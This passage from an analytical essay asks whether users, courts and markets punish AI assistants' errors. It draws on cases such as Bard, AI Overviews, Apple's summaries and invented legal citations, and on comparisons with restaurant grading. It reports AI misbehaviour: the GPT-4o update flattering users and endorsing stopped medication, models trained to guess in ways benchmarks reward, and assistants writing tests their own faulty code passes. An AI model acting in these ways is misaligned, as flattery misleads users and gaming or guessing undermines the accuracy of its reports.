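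Customers did pay more for something the index didn't measure. Closed models, which only their makers can license, cost several times as much as open models with the same score, yet open models never kept a majority of the market. Demirer and colleagues suggest brand reputation, privacy and customer support as possible reasons. If customers pay part of that premium for reputation, AI companies have the kind of future profit that Klein and Leffler thought necessary to keep a seller honest. The data cannot show how much of that profit an inaccurate model would put at risk.

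Customers may not pay for accuracy wherever errors have serious consequences. On OpenRouter, users who wanted help with search engine optimisation (getting web pages to rank higher in search results) paid an average of $1.40 per million tokens of input. Legal users paid $0.16, slightly less than people translating text. But OpenRouter's customers are mostly app developers and start-ups, and large law firms probably buy AI elsewhere.

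On Azure, more than half of the firms used a single model in any given month, and most of the others put over 90% of their usage into one model. A firm that sticks to one model can learn its weaknesses, as an investor can learn that a certain analyst always forecasts too low. But the firm will find it harder to notice that a competing model makes fewer errors.

*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025), an earlier study of OpenRouter, found that developers took up better models within weeks of their release. But when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its users came mainly from Anthropic's previous model, and usage of rival companies' models hardly changed. Customers kept buying it even though Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cost less than half as much for input and scored 73% on a coding test, compared with Claude's 60%. Fradkin could not tell whether Claude was better in ways the test missed or whether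 customers were attached to the brand or to tools built around it.

### Google's telescope and pizza glue

Google introduced its chatbot Bard in February 2023 with an advertisement that contained a mistake. In it, a parent asked which discoveries by the James Webb Space Telescope to tell a nine-year-old about, and Bard answered that the telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. Another telescope had done that in 2004. Astronomers pointed out the mistake on Twitter, but the parent in the advertisement would probably have repeated it to the child.

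Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value on the day the error made the news, but investors had other reasons to sell. Microsoft had shown its own AI search engine the day before, and a Google event that morning had disappointed people who expected a strong reply. A week later, an independent researcher pointed out that Microsoft's demonstration also contained errors, including misstated figures from a company's financial report. Microsoft's shares did not fall in the same way, so investors probably cared more about whether Google had fallen behind than about whether Bard was accurate.

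After Bard's error about the telescope, Google promised more testing, asked its staff to try the chatbot and improve its answers, and opened it to the public six weeks later as an experiment. Hardly anyone outside Google had used Bard before the error, so few people could have stopped using it as a result. The chatbot, since renamed Gemini, now has over 1 billion monthly users, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google's Gemini AI app passes 1 billion monthly active users* (2026).

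In May 2024 Google began showing AI Overviews, which are AI-written summaries, above the search results of everyone in the United States, so the next embarrassing errors reached existing customers. Within days, users were sharing a summary that recommended adding glue to pizza sauce to make the cheese stick, and another that advised eating a small rock every day. The glue came from an old joke on Reddit and the rock from the satirical website The Onion. People could spot these mistakes without expert knowledge, unlike the telescope error. These errors probably gave the public a poor idea of the more plausible ones it was missing.

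At the end of the month Google said it had made more than a dozen changes. It limited the use of satire and of posts by ordinary users, and showed fewer summaries for odd questions and health questions. It also said some screenshots were fakes. A little over a year later, AI Overviews had 2 billion monthly users. This is weak evidence that people had forgiven the errors, because Google decides which searches get a summary and offers no setting to turn them off. People do have to choose AI Mode, a separate conversational search, which 林 reports has also passed 1 billion monthly users.

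### Apple's news alerts and OpenAI's flattering model

In late 2024 Apple's iPhones began to summarise groups of notifications with AI, including news alerts, and some summaries put false claims under news publishers' names. One summary of BBC alerts falsely said that Luigi Mangione, the man charged with murdering the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. A summary of *New York Times* alerts said that the Israeli prime minister had been arrested, when a court had only issued a warrant.

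The BBC complained to Apple about its AI news summaries in December 2024, and journalists' organisations called on Apple to remove them. Both had good reason to worry, because many people blame the outlet when an AI system misreports its news. Apple first promised a clearer label, then suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps in January 2025 after further errors. It brought them back later that year as an opt-in feature, with a warning that a summary could change a headline's meaning.

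The pressure behind this outcome came from publishers, who had reputations to protect and a way to make their complaint heard. Users had little to do with it. They could already turn the summaries off, but Apple publishes no figures on how many did. Its iPhone revenue rose about 4% in the financial year that included the suspension, and few people would replace a phone because of a bad news summary.

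In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users seemed to like the change at first, but it made the model praise foolish business plans and support people who said they had stopped taking their medication. Users posted the replies online. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the model had become annoying, and the company began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it.

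OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened other signals that had held flattery in check. Some testers had felt that something was off. But the standard tests looked good and people in a trial seemed to prefer the update, so OpenAI released it. Afterwards the company said it would test for sycophancy before each release and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch, even if the ratings were favourable.

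The model did well in private ratings but was mocked in public, perhaps because flattery is easier to notice when somebody else receives it. The mockery made OpenAI withdraw the model. The usage figures show no sign that users punished the company. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users just before the update and 700 million four months later. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 that August, so many people missed the older model that the company quickly restored it for paying customers. The version they missed did not include the faulty update, but it was still warmer than GPT-5.

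### Tests that reward guessing

Adam Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, argued in September 2025 that AI models guess partly because developers' grading rewards it. Some errors start when a model first learns to predict text. A person's birthday can't be worked out from general patterns, so a model that has seen the date only once will often get it wrong. Later training could teach the model to say when it doesn't know, but most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know".

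Suppose that a model has narrowed a question to four equally likely answers. A guess earns 0.25 points on average, and abstaining earns 0, so a model that always guesses will rank above an equally knowledgeable one that admits ignorance. A penalty of one third of a point for each wrong answer removes the gain:

0.25 × 1 − 0.75 × 1/3 = 0

If a model should answer only when its confidence is above t, the penalty for a wrong answer has to be t / (1 − t) points. With a penalty of one point, guessing is worthwhile only above 50% confidence, and with a penalty of three points, only above 75%. Kalai and colleagues want test instructions to state the penalty so that a model can adjust how cautious it is.

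OpenAI illustrated the problem with two of its own models on a test of factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. A small version of GPT-5 answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores higher, but if a third of a point is subtracted for each wrong answer, it scores −1 per 100 questions and the newer model scores about 13. Nine of the ten widely used tests that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for abstaining.

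Testers had begun to penalize wrong answers. When it launched its recall test, Artificial Analysis (2025) also argued that grading without a penalty encourages models and the companies training them to attempt every question. It added that in tasks such as coding, an attempt that may fail can still be useful. The test's net score deducts a point for each wrong answer. The company's overall ranking, the Intelligence Index, now gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on this test and 5% to not hallucinating (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

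That 5% can decide which company comes first. If Artificial Analysis subtracts the hallucination rate from 100, Carbon's lower hallucination rate gave it about two index points over Opus 5.5. Carbon led by one point when it took first place in October. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) also attributed part of Google's earlier gains to fewer hallucinations. Google's improvement came within a year of the launch of a public test that measured guessing. The timing is consistent with Google responding to the test, though it may have been working on the problem anyway.

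OpenAI's rate rose instead, from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, which would have lowered the model's overall score by less than half a point. Improvements elsewhere raised that score by five points and put the model in second place, and OpenAI cut the price by 20%. A company can therefore lose points for guessing and still rise in the ranking if it gains more points for other abilities.

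Better tests may not be enough if customers prefer an assistant that always has an answer. Argon got only 2% of the recall questions wrong, but it didn't fully answer about half of them. People who rate AI replies tend to like complete and confident ones, and might stop using an assistant that admitted ignorance so often. Kalai and colleagues' argument explains why developers who want to top a ranking would train models to guess, but it doesn't show that they would stop if the rankings changed.

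Tests for professional work can be much stricter. Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers, worked with Artificial Analysis on a test of 120 legal tasks. Three judges compare each piece of work with the source documents, and any material hallucination reduces its score to zero, even if it meets every other requirement.

### What courts and clients do about invented sources

Lawyers have reason to want a test that strict, because an invented case in a court filing is easier to catch than most AI errors. Opposing lawyers benefit from finding it, and anyone with access to a legal database can check whether the case exists. In 2023, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for citing cases that ChatGPT had made up.

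Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had listed 1,598 American court cases involving invented citations, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. In one case, the court imposed more than $110,000 in sanctions over 15 nonexistent cases and eight made-up quotations. These figures need some caution, since Voss also reports a 4.2% hallucination rate for Gemini 4 Carbon, while Artificial Analysis reports 11%. Some of the increase must also come from judges and opposing lawyers checking more carefully.

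Suppose, for illustration, that a lawyer saves $600 of work by not checking the citations in a filing. With a fine of $5,000, the saving is worth the risk if the chance of being caught is below 12%. With a penalty of $110,000, the chance would have to be below about 0.5%. Most penalties are far smaller than $110,000, and many lawyers who file invented cases probably don't know they are taking a risk. In July 2025 a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case, reasoning that there would be fewer filings with invented cases if fines and embarrassment deterred lawyers.

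These penalties fall on lawyers. They affect an AI company only if law firms then buy a more accurate tool, ban the one they had, or demand compensation. A firm may just as reasonably keep the tool and have someone check every citation, which would reduce the harm but give the AI company no reason to improve.

In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte delivered a report to an Australian government department under a contract worth about A$440,000. Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that did not exist, including a book attributed to one of his colleagues. Deloitte refunded the last instalment of its fee and published a corrected version, which disclosed the use of an OpenAI model. The department said that the report's recommendations still stood.

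A few weeks later, journalists in Canada found false citations in a health workforce plan that Deloitte had written for the government of Newfoundland and Labrador, at a cost of about C$1.6 million. The Australian refund was tiny for a firm that takes in about $70 billion a year, though the embarrassment may lead other clients to check its work more carefully. In both cases the client had accepted and published the report before outsiders found the errors. Public criticism fell mostly on Deloitte, which had chosen to use AI and put its name on the result.

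## What the cases share, and an estimate for AI

An error hurts a source only if the audience notices it, blames the right source, thinks less of that source and relies on it less, and the source loses income or standing as a result. The table shows how far errors got through these steps in ten cases. "Held" means most errors passed the step, "partly" means some did, and "broke" means few did.

| Case | Noticing | Blame | Lower estimate | Less reliance | Lost income or standing |
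|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political pundits | Broke | Held | Unclear | Unclear | Partly |
| StockTwits tipsters | Broke | Held | Unclear | Broke | Unclear |
| Rating agencies after 2007 | Held | Partly | Held | Partly | Broke |
| The Sun on Merseyside | Held | Held | Held | Held | Partly |
| Fox News's false fraud claims | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Broke | Held, through a lawsuit |
| News outlets after a correction | Held | Held | Partly | Broke | Unclear |
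| Tornado forecasters | Broke | Held | Partly | Partly | No income at stake |
| Researchers after a retraction | Partly | Partly | Held | Held | Partly |
| US health agencies | Partly | Partly | Held | Unclear | Unclear |
| AI assistants | Broke | Partly | Partly | Partly | Broke |

The entries are judgements, and some are based on thin evidence. In the correction experiments, for example, researchers told people about the errors, so fewer people would notice them in ordinary life.

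### Conditions that go with punishment

Audiences punished The Sun, on Merseyside, and researchers with a retracted paper most severely. In both cases the audience could check the claim without relying on the source. Merseysiders knew people who had been at the match, and scientists could read the journal's notice and repeat the experiment. The false claim also hurt the audience, by insulting their neighbours or wasting months of laboratory work. People knew who had made the claim, and they could easily buy another newspaper or cite another paper.

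The response seems to weaken when any one of these conditions is missing. People who follow baseball forecasters learn the results the same night but lose nothing when a forecast fails, and confident accounts have large followings anyway. Investors lost fortunes on mortgage ratings and knew which agencies had issued them, but the market could hardly do without ratings. Viewers could drop a pundit without losing anything, but they have no record of what he got wrong.

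Some cases do not fit. Fox News lost viewers in 2020 after an accurate report that those viewers thought was wrong, so an audience's ability to check a source helps accuracy only if its own information is good. Scientists meet every condition above, yet they hardly cite a paper less after a failed replication, perhaps because a failed replication leaves more room for argument than a retraction does. And S&P lost its business in rating one kind of mortgage bond after withdrawing ratings it no longer stood behind, so its customers may have punished the correction more than the error.

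Ten cases can't show which conditions cause punishment, especially since the Liverpool boycott is famous because boycotts like it are rare.

### How many answers it takes to compare two assistants

For AI assistants, a simple calculation shows how much the noticing rate matters. Suppose one assistant gets 10% of questions wrong and another gets 5% wrong. A user has one of them and doesn't know which. If hers is the worse one, each wrong answer doubles the odds that it is (0.10 / 0.05), and each right answer multiplies them by about 0.95 (0.90 / 0.95). Multiplying these likelihood ratios is the same as adding their logarithms, so the expected evidence per question is

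0.10 × ln(0.10 / 0.05) + 0.90 × ln(0.90 / 0.95) = 0.0207

Odds of 20 to 1 require a total of ln 20, or about 3.0, so she needs about 145 questions on average if she notices every error.

If she notices a fifth of the errors, she sees mistakes in 2% of answers from the worse assistant and 1% from the better one:

0.02 × ln(0.02 / 0.01) + 0.98 × ln(0.98 / 0.99) = 0.0039

She now needs about 765 questions. A fifth is close to the rate at which people overrode a chatbot's wrong answers in an experiment by Shaw and Nave. They gave 359 people seven short reasoning problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. Two thirds could consult a chatbot programmed to give the right answer on some problems and confidently state the tempting one on others. When people consulted it and it was wrong, they overrode it 20% of the time. In a later experiment in the series, paying participants for right answers and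 telling them the result after each problem raised that rate from 20.0% to 42.3%, according to Shimabukuro (2026).

| Share of errors noticed | Where the share comes from | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | A perfect checker | 145 |
| 42% | Reasoning problems, with pay and feedback | 360 |
| 38% | Answers that broke a stated requirement | 400 |
| 20% | Reasoning problems, without pay or feedback | 765 |
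| 5% | Factual errors, in a pilot with 21 people | 3,100 |

A user who asks five checkable questions a day would take five months to ask 765 and about 20 months to ask 3,100. By then the company will probably have replaced the model.

Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that the user never suspects a correct answer. Shaw and Nave's participants also overrode the chatbot 7% of the time when it was right. A user who counted every answer she overrode as an error would need nearly 11,000 questions, because her false suspicions would obscure the small difference between the assistants. The calculation also assumes that she notices the same share of errors from both. If she noticed a fifth of the worse assistant's errors and two fifths of the better one's, she would see mistakes in 2% of answers from each and could not tell them apart, however many questions she asked. This could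 happen if the worse assistant wrote more fluently.

People may not react much to the errors they do notice. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports that after an AI recommendation that seemed obviously wrong to them, people changed their answer in response to the next recommendation 11% of the time, compared with 22% otherwise. But after allowing for differences between people, rounds and recommendations, the gap shrank to less than one percentage point. Most of the original gap apparently came from people who seldom followed the AI anyway. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, access to the chatbot raised people's confidence in their answers by 12 points although the chatbot was wrong about half the time, and their confidence did not fall detectably when they received more wrong answers.

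### Three estimates

Reputational feedback is at 100% strength if users notice every error, blame the company responsible and reduce their reliance as much as a Bayesian would. The estimates below are judgements on that scale, not measurements. A negative figure means users reward the less accurate answer.

| Use | Range | Middle estimate | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code and other work that can be tested | 15% to 70% | 30% | Tests catch most errors |
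| Factual questions from the public | 1% to 30% | 6% | How many errors people notice |
| Advice and contested opinion | −20% to +10% | −5% | People return to the AI they rate highly |

For code and factual questions, the estimate multiplies the share of errors noticed, the share blamed on the AI company and the strength of the response. The strength of the response ranges from 35% to 80% in both cases, with a middle value of 50%. The low end comes from the diagram experiment, in which Anthis and colleagues found that bids fell about a third as much as a Bayesian's would have. Each final range runs from the product of all the low values to the product of all the high ones, so the true value is unlikely to be near either end.

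Users can see that code contains an error when it fails to run or fails a test. I assume they notice 50% to 90% of coding errors, and that they blame the AI for 80% to 95% of those and their own instructions for the rest.

The middle estimate uses 70% and 90%. Buyers of code seem to care about quality, since Demirer and colleagues found that programmers use models close to the best available, while much weaker models dominate role-play and translation. Programming is harder than translation, which would explain some of the difference. The estimate would fall sharply if tests caught fewer errors, and an assistant that misunderstands a task can write tests that its own wrong code passes.

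For factual questions, the estimate assumes that people notice 5% to 40% of errors and blame the AI company for 65% to 90% of those, with middle values of 15% and 80%. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment with a model that was usually wrong on the questions asked. People answered 27% of the questions correctly without the model and 9% with it, and the share who admitted they didn't know fell from 44% to 3%. When people using the model were paid for accuracy, correct answers rose only to 16% and admissions of not knowing to 8%.

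In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), experts who read AI answers to scholarly questions rarely caught invented citations, and only by chance, as when one of them saw mistakes in their own name. When experts checked answers against a list of error types, some kinds of hallucination were among the errors they identified most often. Among the users Ryser and colleagues surveyed, 58% of those who had met a hallucination said poor content had alerted them to it. Well-written false answers lack that clue, so people could notice a smaller share of errors as models improve. If people noticed 40% of errors instead of 15%, the middle estimate would rise from 6% to 16%.

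Advice is different because users can like an answer for being wrong. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one AI model different instructions and had 398 people either discuss policy questions with it or get its comments on their emails. The version told to put accuracy before agreement was right 82% of the time when a simulated user repeatedly challenged its answers to factual questions, compared with 60% for the model without special instructions and 9% for the most flattering version. Yet participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than all the others, and trusted it less than the model without special instructions. The flattering versions were rated no better than that model, which already agreed with users' stated views 72% of the time on one test. A company therefore has little to gain by making its model more flattering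 and could lose approval by making it less so.

The preference for agreement can outlast a single conversation. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) followed 1,364 people for three weeks, most of whom discussed personal matters with an AI. Those with an agreeable AI became nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask friends and family. The gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale than among people with a neutral AI, mainly because those with the agreeable AI felt understood.

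The low end of the estimate, −20%, comes from a rough comparison. People in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues were 13% more likely to want to use the agreeable AI again. A Bayesian in the diagram experiment would have bid 68% more for a tool that failed once in ten attempts than for one that failed five times. If these figures are comparable, the reward for agreement is about a fifth as strong as full feedback on accuracy and pushes in the opposite direction. The high end allows for advice whose results the user sees, such as how to word a complaint that then succeeds or fails. The estimate assumes that what people say about using an AI again predicts what they do. If it doesn't, the feedback on advice is probably close to zero.

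### What restaurant grades show about a public score

If users can't tell good assistants from bad ones, testers could do it for them and publish a score. The best-known precedent is in Los Angeles County, which in 1998 began requiring restaurants to post hygiene grades in their windows, although each city in the county decided whether to make posting compulsory. Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), found that restaurants' inspection scores rose, customers began to respond to differences in hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by about 20%.

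Nearly 30 other jurisdictions adopted restaurant grades, and in most debates over adopting them, someone cited the fall in illness. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined that fall in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, after planning a trial of grades around Seattle. They extended the hospital records from five years to 26 and added reports of laboratory-confirmed illnesses.

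The longer records showed a large salmonella outbreak across Southern California, which investigators traced mainly to contaminated eggs. Cases peaked around 1994 and were already falling when Los Angeles introduced its grades. In neighbouring Orange County, which had no grades, the salmonella rate fell 56% between 1994 and 1999, compared with 53% in Los Angeles. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to the rest of Southern California, it produced a similar apparent effect of grades in counties that had not changed their grading.

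In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their result. Illness fell in Los Angeles relative to central and northern California, but they agreed that the fall was not significant relative to the rest of Southern California. The second comparison is better because those counties had the same outbreak. So there is little good evidence that the grades made anybody healthier.

Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the other findings, that scores rose and customers paid attention. *Transparency Policy* reports that the share of restaurants with an A grew from 58% at the start to 83% by 2003. Some of that increase could have come from inspectors grading more generously. But Jin and Leslie (2009), in *Reputational Incentives for Restaurant Hygiene*, found that posted grades improved hygiene even at chains and in areas with many repeat customers, where reputation already gave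 restaurants a reason to keep clean. They concluded that reputation can be a poor substitute for full information.

A public score for AI would therefore probably change which assistants some people choose and encourage companies to raise their scores. It might not reduce the number of people who act on false answers, because a company could improve on the kinds of questions tested and still make as many errors elsewhere, just as a restaurant can clean only what the inspector checks.

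Where the score appears also matters. *Digitizing Disclosure* studied San Francisco restaurants whose hygiene scores appeared on the review site Yelp. Posting the scores reduced customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to others, and an alert on the worst ones reduced those intentions by a further 9%. Restaurants that received an alert were less likely to get a second one. AI scores mostly appear on specialist websites, which few people open before asking an AI a question.

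All the computer scientists interviewed for *The Trust Paradox* (2026) distrusted AI leaderboards but still used them as a rough guide, choosing models mainly on the advice of colleagues. Their distrust is partly justified. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) shows that top scores are usually too high, because the model in first place has often been lucky as well as good. If ten equally good models each had a 90% chance of answering any question on a 500-question test, the best would typically score about 92%. A longer test reduces this error, and a tester can ask far more questions than any user.

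### One error, one fix

A public score should work better for AI than for restaurants. Los Angeles needed about 75,000 inspections in 2003, and each covered only one kitchen. A tester who examines one AI model learns something about the answers that all its users get, at least until the company updates it. The company can also correct an error for all those users at once, whereas each restaurant has to clean its own kitchen.

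The company can also find its errors even if few users notice them. Suppose a million people ask a question and get the same false answer. If 5% notice, and one in a thousand of those complains, the company receives 50 complaints. It can see a pattern in them, while a single user could learn little from one wrong answer. How quickly the company acts depends on whether it expects to gain from acting. The estimates above suggest that users alone put little pressure on it to correct factual errors, and may push it in the wrong direction on advice.

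The same scale makes errors harder to catch. Two friends who ask the same assistant may get the same false answer and take their agreement as confirmation, whereas if they read different newspapers they may discover that one of them is misinformed. A bad update also reaches everyone at once, as OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o did. A company under public pressure can correct the answers people are laughing at without reducing its overall error rate, and few users could tell.

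Jin and Leslie found that franchised restaurants tend to rely on the chain's reputation while doing less to maintain it. Companies that build products on somebody else's model may do the same. For example, an airline whose chatbot runs on a well-known model may skip the checks that would catch the chatbot's errors. A score for the model would not reveal this, so testers would also have to examine the finished product.

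Users also can't yet draw conclusions from a missing score. In Los Angeles, Jin and Leslie found no significant difference between cities that required restaurants to post their grades and cities that made posting voluntary, though part of that comparison uses the disputed hospital data. Diners who see an A in most windows may reasonably suspect a restaurant that posts no grade. People who use AI assistants have never had a score beside each answer, so they have no reason to be suspicious when one is missing.
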